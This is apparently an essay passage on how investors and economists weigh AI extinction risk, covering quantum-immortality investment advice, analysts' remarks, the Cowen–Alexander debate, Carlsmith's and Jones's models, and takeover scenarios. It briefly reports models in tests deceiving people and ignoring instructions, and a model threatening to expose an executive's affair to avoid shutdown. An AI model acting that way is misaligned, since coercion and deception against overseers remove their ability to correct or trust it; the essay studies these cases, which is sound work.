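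Berezin raised the best objection himself. In his example, Bill buys a lottery ticket and arranges for a friend to kill him in his sleep unless the ticket wins. Every copy of Bill that wakes up is a millionaire, but the scheme is a terrible idea because it kills the losers without creating any more winners. Berezin says that it shrinks Bill's "measure of existence", the number of versions of him that are alive. An AI that kills everyone on 60% of branches shrinks everyone's measure of existence in the same way. The other 40% of branches are no more numerous or prosperous than they would have been, so a reader who plans only for those is leaving the rest out of the calculation.

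Berezin's retirement advice gives no weight to the worlds where people died, but his argument about nuclear war does. He asks whether the risk of nuclear war between 1950 and 1990 could have been 10% a year. If it had been, he calculates, only 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, of worlds would have survived, and most observers would have lived near the start of the period. Since his readers find themselves in 2021, he concludes that the risk was probably much lower.

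Miller and Turchin, who both think quantum immortality quite likely, frame the puzzle as a bet. If you are sure to find yourself alive after dangerous AI arrives, either the risk was small or you were very lucky. The usual rules of evidence suggest that this doesn't justify betting now that the risk is small, because you would find yourself alive in either case.

Being conscious also doesn't imply being rich. Berezin notes that someone who survives a plane crash is more likely to wake up in agony in a hospital than unhurt. In some timelines where readers survive, AI has taken control and left only a few people alive, and it is hard to see why shares would be worth anything there. So even someone who firmly believes in many-worlds would need a further argument before buying AI shares on these grounds.

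### What clients should do if he is wrong

In *What Happens If AI Can Do Everything Better Than Humans?* (June 2025), his other recent report on advanced AI, Berezin expected real incomes to rise "provided that humanity can overcome the existential risks", with the largest gains going to owners of land and natural resources. The report's summary leaves out the metaphysics. According to a 2025 Investing.com story with the same title, BCA assigned a high probability to extreme outcomes but offered few timelines or triggers.

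| Report | Forecast | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extinction from any cause: 50% by 2290, 95% by 2710 | There is less reason to save; prefer shares to bonds |
| 2021 | Even odds of extinction by 2790, probably sooner because of AI | Own more speculative shares |
| 2023 | More than 50% chance that AI wipes out humanity by mid-century | Plan to live past 100; prefer land and commodities to technology shares; expect higher interest rates |
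| 2025 | Higher incomes if humanity overcomes the risks | Own land and natural resources |
| May 2026 | AI may lead to humanity's demise | Be optimistic about AI |

Much of the advice on what to own would still hold if both arguments failed. Berezin prefers land to technology shares because AI cannot make more land but may quickly make today's technology obsolete. Extinction would wipe out both investments, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. His preference for speculative shares has weaker support. He derived it from the comfort a losing gambler would take in knowing that another version of himself had won, and the gambler would have no such comfort if no other version existed.

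How much to save depends on which of the arguments one accepts. In 2016 he wrote that saving for a rainy day is less appealing if the rain "consists of fire and brimstone", and that lower saving would mean lower bond prices. In 2023, BCA forecast extinction within the lifetimes of most of his readers but told them to prepare for an unusually long old age. For anyone who believes that forecast but rejects the claim about surviving timelines, the 2016 advice is right. A 40-year-old who thinks there is an even chance that nobody will be alive in 2050 has a strong reason to spend more now. If both the claim and the forecast are wrong, she should save as much as she would have anyway.

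It is difficult to judge how far Berezin acts on all this. He told clients that the 2021 report was "not for everyone" and sent it out four days before Christmas as a subscription bonus. In it he also said that they should still make wills and buy life insurance, because almost all versions of them will die. In October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI boom risks market correction if productivity lags*, he told an audience at the brokerage Emkay Global that the core risk from AI "is financial and about timing". He meant that profits may arrive too slowly to justify the more than $1 trillion that the five largest cloud companies are likely to spend next year. He thought 2028 was the more dangerous year for a US recession, with a possible fall of about 50% in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index.

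All of this is consistent with a forecast of extinction by 2050, since a market crash in 2028 could come first. But Berezin also described real bond yields near 3% as attractive. A lender who believed in a steady 2.5% annual risk of extinction would see most of that yield as compensation for the chance of never being repaid. Berezin may think the danger comes later, or he may keep his views on extinction separate from his views on bonds.

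### What analysts said in September 2026

Other analysts rarely spoke about extinction unless journalists asked them to. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked several of them about it two days after Coxon's resignation. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings and data company S&P, answered "No" when she asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and said that "Does this company end civilization?" was not a question that came up in his meetings. He was describing investors' questions, not his own view of the risk.

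Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that investors were concentrating on revenue because AI companies had grown so fast. The danger might even help these companies, because if AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, businesses and governments will no longer have a choice about buying it to defend themselves. Singh thought this sort of attention was just what a company wants while it is selling shares to the public.

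The argument works for some dangers. A bank that fears AI-assisted hacking will pay for AI that finds the holes in its software first, and it will keep paying as long as the hackers keep improving. But this is profitable only if the customers survive and the defence works reasonably well. Nobody has a reason to buy a product that can't protect them, and a frightened government might restrict the sellers instead of buying from them. Paul Kedrosky, the investor who joked about the last plane out of Saigon, told Peck that investors were "all over the map" and that some had a similar fear, that the talk of doom might lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's.

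Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, came closest to comparing the risks. He found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had estimated the odds of disaster. But as an investor, he was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about security and operational failures that cost money. He cited the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which released a faulty software update in July 2024 and lost a large part of its market value. CrowdStrike's shares later recovered, and a fund manager who had held fewer of them that July would have beaten her rivals. An investor gains no such advantage from foreseeing extinction, so Malek could hold the same view whether he put the chance of it at 0.01% or at 20%.

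When Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risks to humanity, Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow. The newspaper's *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reports that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, and that in the same week OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations. If Anthropic had to hold back a model, it would still have to pay for the data centres but would have less to sell. An investor can accept this reasoning without believing that AI could kill anyone, because it only requires companies or regulators to take the possibility seriously enough to delay a product.

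Michael Burry, who became famous for predicting the collapse of the US housing market, called the big American AI companies' push for a slowdown "self-serving", according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. He argued that Chinese and open-source developers were catching up, and that a slowdown would protect the American companies' lead while making their products sound extraordinarily powerful. The article pointed out that Anthropic had been warning about catastrophic risks for years before it had shares to sell to the public. If Burry is right about why executives talk about the danger, their warnings are weaker evidence of it, but the danger may still be real.

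Peck's headline refers to "investors" in general, but her article names four people. Two sell analysis, and two manage money or advise on it. Their remarks show that some people in the profession hold these views, but not how common the views are. A reporter who called four other people might have found someone else who shares Berezin's view.

### Banks, asset managers and the word "existential"

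Large financial institutions use the word "existential" in their research, but often in a looser sense than human extinction. AllianceBernstein's *The influence of AI on markets* argues that markets quickly price in innovations that raise growth but "do a terrible job of pricing in big, existential outcomes". The passage is about how society and politics might respond to AI, including who gains and who loses, rather than about extinction. The firm recommends a wider mix of investments and a longer horizon for its analysts, which makes sense for social upheaval but would not protect anyone from human extinction. The Canadian bank RBC wrote that AI's promises look as profound as its "existential threats" and then turned to economic considerations, such as the prospect of an "infinite surplus".

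Research on a single company shows more clearly where analysts would have to account for extinction. In *Anthropic*, a June note from the private-markets data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) scored the company 8.2 out of 10, three months before Coxon resigned. The score combined capital efficiency, revenue quality, independence in computing power, governance, and the ability to keep competitors out, none of which covers harm to the public. Anthropic's legal duty to balance its mission against shareholders' returns is supposed to help it put safety first, but Rolfes describes it as a "structural risk" to investors. The worst case Rolfes valued was thin profit margins, which would make Anthropic worth 70% to 81% less than its $965 billion valuation.

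Analysts could fairly easily include extinction in such a calculation. Rolfes assumed that investors require a return of 12% a year and that cash flows grow by 3% a year in the long run. Adding a 1% annual chance that all cash flows stop for ever, which is roughly Hubinger's estimate spread evenly over time, lowers Anthropic's value by about 15%. That is well over $100 billion, but it is smaller than the range in Rolfes' central case, where the company was worth between 9% and 43% less than its valuation. An analyst who fully accepted Hubinger's estimate would therefore still have good reason to spend most of her time on profit margins.

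Investors can trade on a forecast of economic collapse much more easily than on a forecast of human extinction. In February 2026 Citrini Research published a 7,000-word scenario in which AI agents push US unemployment to 10.2% by June 2028. Within 24 hours the S&P 500 had fallen by more than 1% and IBM had suffered its worst share-price drop in 25 years, according to The Business Times' *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is*. Other news may have contributed to the fall, but the scenario gave investors specific shares to sell. In it, the software company ServiceNow loses 15% of its contracts and its shares fall 18% by October 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the non-profit AI Futures Project in which superintelligent machines could annihilate humanity by 2030, gives traders no comparable guidance. The Business Times columnist found it more outlandish than Citrini's scenario but argued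 with greater conviction.

### Investors who have taken sides

The hedge-fund manager Paul Tudor Jones has given the best-known warning from Wall Street. On CNBC in May 2025 he said that AI posed a threat to humanity "in our lifetimes", and he cited a 10% chance that it would kill half of humanity within 20 years. He was recounting a discussion at a small private technology conference, though news reports often attributed the number to him. He did not name the speakers, so nobody can check who held the view or what reasoning lay behind it. The scenario would also leave about four billion people alive, so it falls short of extinction. Jones was nonetheless alarmed, and he called for the government to act. That October he said on CNBC that the ingredients were in place for a powerful final rally in share prices, and that he would want to own technology shares, among other things, until the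 end of the year. He may have been sincere both times, since he was talking about the next two decades in May and less than three months in October.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects the idea of existential risk from AI. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the belief that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that living things have goals because evolution made them compete to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and has no goals. He also complained that people who predict doom have no testable hypothesis.

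The complaint has some force, because nobody can run an experiment on extinction and the predictions rarely include a date by which the people making them would abandon them. The argument about goals is weaker. A chess program has never competed to survive and wants nothing, but it can still beat a human player. The risk depends on whether a system pursues an objective competently, which was Berezin's point about AutoGPT. In tests described by the Los Angeles Times, models ignored instructions, hacked companies and deceived people. These results also count against the assumption that software does only what its owners intend, but they are far from showing that it could kill everyone.

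In October 2023 Andreessen published a manifesto in which he listed existential risk among enemy ideas and wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths. In August 2025 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, became a main backer of Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict regulation of AI. The firm also owns stakes in many AI companies, so it would have a business reason to spend this money even if he had private doubts.

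Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has funded both AI companies and efforts to restrain them. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He also co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk, Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and he gives large sums to AI safety research. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which would have applied to Anthropic. He has said that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic also added to the number of competitors. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

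Ian Hogarth, a British investor who had backed dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, wrote in the Financial Times in April 2023 that the world must slow down the race to "God-like AI", which could make humanity obsolete or extinct. Two months later the British government chose him to chair its new AI taskforce. The taskforce is now the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities. To take the job, Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build such models, even though he expected AI to succeed. Anthropic's valuation has since risen from a few billion dollars to hundreds of billions.

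## What economists have argued about extinction forecasts

Economists who reject extinction forecasts disagree about how transformative AI will be. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University thinks it is a transformational technology. In Topol's *Tyler Cowen, the prototypic polymath*, he says he has already seen artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Yet in an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to have a fairly small effect over the next ten years. Evidence that AI is improving quickly would therefore weaken Acemoglu's position but barely affect Cowen's, which is about the limits of what anyone can know.

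### Radical uncertainty

Cowen argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that we have little idea what AI will lead to, just as people who saw the first printing presses or coal-fired engines had little idea what those would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility.

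Cowen also gives a reason to distrust people who have reasoned their way into fearing AI. He argues that destruction is easier to describe than a working future society, which has many parts that must fit together. The longer someone reasons about AI from scratch, the harder it becomes to see how such a society would work, and the more pessimistic she gets, whether or not the danger is real. If he is right, a detailed and persuasive account of how AI kills everyone is poor evidence that it will.

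The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander argues that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, nobody would relax just because the outcome was unpredictable. He adds that past experience can support opposite conclusions. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, none has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species arose and its predecessor died out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, which he says Cowen did not give.

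Alexander is right that ignorance can't justify a low number. But his own rule, to give a statement a 50% chance when we know nothing about it, isn't much better, because "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" can't all be 50% likely. He bases his 33% estimate for extinction on other arguments, of the kind Cowen distrusts, and doesn't answer Cowen's point that disaster is easy to imagine. That ease may well bias estimates upward, though nobody has measured by how much.

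A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* gave a different reply, that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design will melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation over two centuries. Researchers might likewise be able to identify a flaw in how companies train AI. The comparison would be stronger if researchers had a theory of AI systems as good as reactor physics.

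Cowen also argues on practical grounds that standing still isn't an option, because he thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and that a pause could give China the lead. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme. But in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) says the worriers are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner argues for a crash programme for alignment, modelled on the American effort to develop Covid vaccines, rather than a shutdown or an unrestrained race.

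The strength of Cowen's practical argument depends on the probability of extinction, which he declines to give. Faster cures for diseases could easily justify a 0.1% risk, but Chinese leadership in AI would have to be terrible to justify going ahead at 30%.

### The demand for a model

A month later, in Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), Cowen looked for a refereed paper in a leading scientific journal with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 couldn't name one, and neither could the experts he asked. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 30% or more, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He added that people who think the whole future is at stake ought to be obsessed with doing so, if only to persuade everyone else. He granted that none of this makes their claims wrong.

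On the EconTalk podcast, in remarks quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, Cowen compared AI risk with climate change and Covid, for which researchers have models that they test against data. In the simplest epidemic model, the number of new infections each day depends on how many people are infectious, how many are still susceptible, and how easily the disease passes between them. Researchers estimate how easily it spreads from case counts, forecast the following weeks and see how far off they were. A critic can say which number is wrong. Researchers have no comparable data on AI takeovers, so they can't estimate or test a model of them in this way.

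*Where's the foom?* lists three papers that people offered Cowen in reply. One of them, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, comes closest to a calculation. Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
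| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses control to them | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The method shows where people disagree, but it does little to resolve the disagreement. Changing both of the 40% entries to 10% lowers the result to 0.3%, and changing both to 80% raises it to 21%. All six numbers are judgements, and no data can yet show which version is better.

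A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the "mathematical model" post built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once AI's skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee it. The commenter reported that Cowen found it cool but agreed it was not evidence. That seems fair, since a simulation without data only shows what follows from its builder's assumptions about deception. Economists have since published formal models that include human extinction, but they generally take its probability as given and calculate what to do about it.

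The lack of a tested model is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because nobody could have tested one even if the risk were high. It is a reason to doubt every precise figure, including sceptics' estimates that the chance of extinction is below 1%, since no economist has a tested model for those either.

### Modest effects, bottlenecks and sudden takeovers

Acemoglu's scepticism is about what AI will be able to do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he started from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, measured by its value. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for a little under a quarter of that within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work. On that work he expected costs to fall by about 14.4%, once he had allowed for spending on things other than labour. The gain in productivity is the product of the two:

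4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

That is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu also warned that some of what AI adds to GDP, such as better tools for manipulating people online, would make people worse off. In a 2024 column, *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong*, he argued that worrying about the motives of machines distracts from the people and companies that control them.

The calculation doesn't bear directly on extinction because it has no term for loss of life. Its result is small because Acemoglu assumed AI would take over only a small share of work. He took the figure of just under a quarter from a study of computer vision, done before AI systems could write and run whole programs by themselves. If AI systems come to do most office work by 2034, the share he assumed will be too low and his forecast will be wrong. His focus on human control doesn't rule out disaster either, because a person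 could use AI to cause one. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

Other economists expect AI to be very capable but to change the economy slowly. Cowen said in Sana Labs' interview *Tyler Cowen* that an employee who once needed four hours for a memo now writes it in ten minutes and takes the rest as leisure, which output statistics don't record. Bottlenecks slow the change further. If AI instantly does 90% of the work on a new drug, but the other 10%, the clinical trials, takes as long as ever, the drug arrives in a tenth of the time, however capable the AI is. If AI can do only half the work, the drug takes half the time. An economy with many such bottlenecks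 speeds up much less than the tasks AI can do.

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers that AI can manage its own adoption. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire specialists to install and protect them, and AGI could do those jobs itself. He considers regulation a very strong argument on the other side. The economist Noah Smith has applied the idea of bottlenecks to extinction. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion, he pointed out that an AI would need to control mining, chip factories, data centres and robot manufacturing before it could safely dispense with people. Robots are still rudimentary, so he expects AI to depend on people for physical work for years.

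This is a good argument against an early machine takeover, but it is much less reassuring about weapons, which can be deadly without spreading through the economy. Nuclear weapons, for example, have done almost nothing for productivity, and a few governments hold nearly all of them.

Robin Hanson, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, argues against "foom", the scenario in which one AI system suddenly takes over the world. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he listed what this would require. One system would have to find a way of improving itself that was far better than everyone else's, worked for a wide range of tasks, and kept working through many rounds of improvement. Its owners would have to miss this or do nothing, and its goals would have to change into ones that could lead it to destroy humanity. Hanson thinks this combination is unlikely because innovation usually comes in many small steps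 spread over many firms, and owners test and watch products that matter to them.

If there were five such conditions, each with a 50% chance given the others, their combined probability would be about 3%. But the conditions may be closely linked. A system good at improving itself might also be good at hiding its progress, so the later steps could be much more likely once the first had happened. In comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one reader expected many intermediate technologies before anything superhuman, while another thought a superintelligence would understand how to build almost anything out of atoms without waiting for gradual advances in chemistry. Neither offered evidence. Their disagreement about speed resembles one that 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* found between sceptical and concerned forecasters.

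Hanson's argument also covers only one route to disaster. Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover did not assume that a single system would carry it out, and a terrorist could misuse an AI that doesn't improve itself.

### How Noah Smith changed his mind

Smith worries about misuse, and he has publicly changed his mind about the risk. In December 2025, Smith (2025) wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he wasn't very afraid of superintelligence destroying humanity. He compared asking what it would do to ants five million years ago wondering what humans would do to anthills. About two months later, he wrote that the danger was keeping him up at night.

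His view of language models has changed. In 2023 he thought they could only talk, so they could kill people only by persuading or teaching others to do it. He did not foresee that they would write software and carry out long tasks on their own. He now imagines a terrorist who strips the safeguards from an AI system, has it design a set of highly lethal viruses, and gets automated laboratories to make them. He admits that he is no expert in biology and doesn't know whether this is possible.

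In Shapira's interview *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith said he expects AI to be like a genie before it is like a god. A god would be a superintelligence with stable goals of its own, and he still thinks it very unlikely to kill us because he believes that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. His own comparison for a machine takeover, the European conquest of the Americas, suggests the opposite. A genie would do whatever its owner asks, and some owners want to kill people. Reports of AI agents disobeying orders therefore make him less worried, because a disobedient agent might refuse to help a murderer. He also thinks small accidents warn governments before a large one.

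Shapira's headline needs careful reading because Smith's new figure of roughly 10% covers both extinction and a collapse of civilisation, and he expects there would be survivors. He had previously put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and of collapse at perhaps 1%, so the tenfold increase is mainly in the risk of collapse. When Shapira suggested a 5% chance of a collapse from which humanity never recovers, which would count as an existential catastrophe, Smith said he couldn't give a useful number.

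He arrived at 10% partly by arguing with chatbots, whose estimates rose from 1.5% as he pressed them to consider more dangers. He also looked at a survey of AI researchers, whose answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that society should act as if the second group were right. His reasons for worrying about agents deserve more weight than his 10% estimate.

By March 2026, Smith was criticising AI companies for telling customers that their product might kill everyone. But in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026), he thought the warnings were sincere, and less foolish than the companies' promise to make people economically useless. He compared the executives to the scientists who invented genetic engineering and nuclear technology, some of whom raised the alarm about their own work. He thought the executives carried on mainly because they expected a less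 scrupulous rival to build superintelligence if they didn't.

Smith told Shapira that Chad Jones, a well-known growth economist, had also changed his mind. Jones used to expect AI's greatest benefits and worst dangers to arrive together, Smith said, but now expects the dangers first. If the dangers do come first, the timing matters for policy, because medical advances that arrive after a catastrophe can't make up for it.

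### What an outsider should do with conflicting figures

Most economists can't check the technical arguments, so they must decide how far to trust experts who disagree with one another. The economist Scott Sumner has written about this problem, and the political commentator Richard Hanania, drawing on Sumner, has discussed it too. Hanania cites a survey of researchers in which a quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. He writes that outsiders can normally defer to an expert consensus, but that experts have not reached one on this question.

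Suppose an outsider trusts two experts equally, and one puts the probability of extinction at 1% and the other at 25%. Her own probability should be the average, 13%. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 5.5%. Both figures are well above zero. To justify a figure near zero, she needs a reason to think that the more worried expert is much less reliable, for example that people join the field because they are already afraid.

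One of Hanania's readers objected that the disagreement matters less than it seems, because a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction both call for an effort to make the risk many times smaller. That is plausible for inexpensive precautions but less so for a long ban on advanced AI, which would sacrifice the same benefits in either case but prevent far less expected harm if the risk is 2%. Another reader noted that some optimists may be assuming that governments will step in. If so, it is a mistake to cite their low estimates as a reason not to regulate.

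### Andrew Leigh on why economics neglects extinction

Andrew Leigh, a former economics professor who is now a minister in Australia's Treasury, blames economists' silence on their methods. In a lecture at the University of Tasmania in May, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he argued that the discipline's standard tools suit small changes, risks that somebody can price, and outcomes within a familiar range. Insurers know what to charge for fire cover because they know that about one house in 300 catches fire each year, but there is no such record for extinction.

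He shows what is missing with a standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) *u*(*c*ₜ) *S*ₜ d*t*

Here *c*ₜ is consumption at time *t* and *u* is the wellbeing people get from it. The term with *ρ* gives less weight to later years, and E averages the sum over possible futures. Leigh focuses on *S*ₜ, which is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. An economist who leaves *S* out assumes that humanity survives. A depression lowers *c* for several years before it recovers, whereas extinction sets *S* to 0 permanently and removes all later wellbeing from the sum.

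Economists usually discount the future, which hides much of the loss from extinction. Leigh notes that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives five hundred years from now. Few people would accept that. Leigh also argues that preventing extinction would be worth a great deal of money even to people who care only about those now alive.

He then explains why governments and companies would spend too little on prevention. Future generations can't vote or pay for their own protection. Each country can hope that others will bear the cost. A company keeps the profit from a more capable model but shares the benefits of safety research with its rivals, so capability grows faster than the means of controlling it. A politician who prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to. These are respectable economic arguments, and they explain why low spending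 doesn't prove that the risk is low. But they don't show that the risk is high, because they would apply equally if it were one in a million.

Leigh relies on others for the size of the risk, chiefly the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten. Spread evenly over the century, Ord's figure for AI is about 0.1% a year, a tenth of the rate that Hubinger's estimate implies. Leigh also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. The experiment was a simulation with an invented company, so it shows that models can behave this way when circumstances encourage it, but doesn't measure how often they would in ordinary use.

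Leigh and Cowen both think that nobody can put a reliable probability on the outcome. Cowen concludes that we should go ahead, while Leigh thinks the uncertainty is a reason for more caution, because humanity can't learn from a fatal mistake and try again. On its own, Leigh's principle would apply to almost any technology for which someone can describe an accident fatal to humanity. Cowen also points out that AI might protect us from other existential risks, so delay could be dangerous too. Leigh wants governments to consider how a new technology changes the hazard rate, as they already consider its effects on jobs and growth, and to shift investment towards safety, but he doesn't ask for a halt. Cowen, who has funded alignment research, might accept some of that.

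Leigh published a book on existential risk in 2021, so his concern about it is not new. His holding office does not make the lecture government policy.

### Central banks and the IMF

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr. It includes a chart that extends the history of US income per person along several possible paths. In one, AI surpasses human intelligence and income soars almost without limit. In another, AI turns hostile and income falls to zero because humans go extinct.

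Wynne and Derr did not assign a probability to the extinction path. They wrote that there was little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme, and thought it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, which would leave Americans about 3% richer than otherwise. The chart shows that two economists at a central bank thought extinction worth mentioning to the public, not that they or the Federal Reserve consider it likely.

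In December 2023, the International Monetary Fund's magazine published three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek. AI progresses much as earlier technologies did in the first, while AGI arrives within twenty years in the second and within five in the third. Korinek examined the effects on output and wages. Humanity survives in all three scenarios, but in both AGI scenarios wages eventually collapse because machines can do everything that workers do. Official reports on financial stability are narrower still. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the large economies, focused on dependence on a few technology suppliers, traders whose models all react alike, cyberattacks and poor-quality data. The Bank of England listed similar risks in April 2025. These institutions focus on such risks partly because their job is to keep banks and markets working.

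## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction

Economists' formal models of AI and extinction take the probability of extinction as given, so they don't meet Cowen's demand for a demonstration that the risk is high. Economists use them to calculate how much risk is worth taking for a given gain in income, or how much money is worth spending to reduce the risk. The best-known are by Charles Jones, the Stanford growth economist whose change of mind Noah Smith described to Shapira.

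### Jones's stopping rule

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, but there is also a hazard rate *d* that it kills everyone. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*dT*). Write *u*(*c*) for the wellbeing a person gets from consuming *c* in a year, and count death as zero. Society should then choose *T* to maximise

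expected wellbeing = e^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

To find the best time to stop, consider running the AI for slightly longer. For each extra year, society risks losing *u*(*c*) with probability *d*. In return, consumption rises by *g* × *c*, and each additional unit adds *u*′(*c*) to wellbeing. Society should carry on as long as *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) is larger than *d* × *u*(*c*), and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives

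*v* = *u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ *d*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates its present level from the figure US agencies use for safety rules, which values preventing one death at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 today.

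Population size and the discount rate don't appear in the rule, because they multiply the gains and the losses equally. Jones gets this simple result by assuming that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant. *T* is therefore closer to a measure of how intensively society uses AI than to a calendar date.

In his main example, *g* is 10%, five times the usual US growth rate, and *d* is 1%, a figure he calls "completely made up". Since *g* ÷ *d* is 10, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly *v* rises as people get richer, which depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 1 (log utility), a 1% rise in income adds the same wellbeing at any level of income. If it is 2,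 the same 1% rise adds half as much wellbeing for someone whose income has doubled.

| Relative risk aversion | *v*, with today's *c* set to 1 | *c* when *v* reaches 10 | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln *c* | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The arithmetic is correct. With log utility, ln *c* has to rise by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% a year, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With risk aversion of 2, 7*c* − 1 reaches 10 when *c* is 11 ÷ 7, or 1.57. That takes 4.5 years, and the chance of survival is 96%.

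The results differ so much because the utility functions have different shapes. Log utility has no upper limit, so society can always gain a lot more wellbeing by getting richer. With risk aversion of 2, the function is *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. Wellbeing is 6 today and can't rise above 7 however rich people become, so they should not risk much for the remaining seventh.

If *d* is 2%, *g* ÷ *d* is only 5, which is below today's *v*, so society should stop running AI immediately, whatever its risk aversion. Jones's 1% happens to be close to the annual rate implied by Hubinger's estimate, so someone with log utility could accept that estimate and still want to run AI for four decades if it brought growth of 10% a year.

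The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect far less than that. Their growth forecast for the late 2040s is only 1.5 percentage points higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. If that is all AI contributes, the highest hazard rate worth accepting is 1.5% ÷ 6, or 0.25% a year, about a quarter of Hubinger's rate. By this rule, an economist who expects AI to do little for growth has less reason to accept danger from it, but may also think the danger is smaller.

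In the model, poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her consumption. She would gain from running the AI at a hazard rate of 2%, while the average American should refuse. Everyone faces the same extinction risk, so people can't each choose their own level, and the model doesn't resolve this disagreement.

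### When AI also lengthens life

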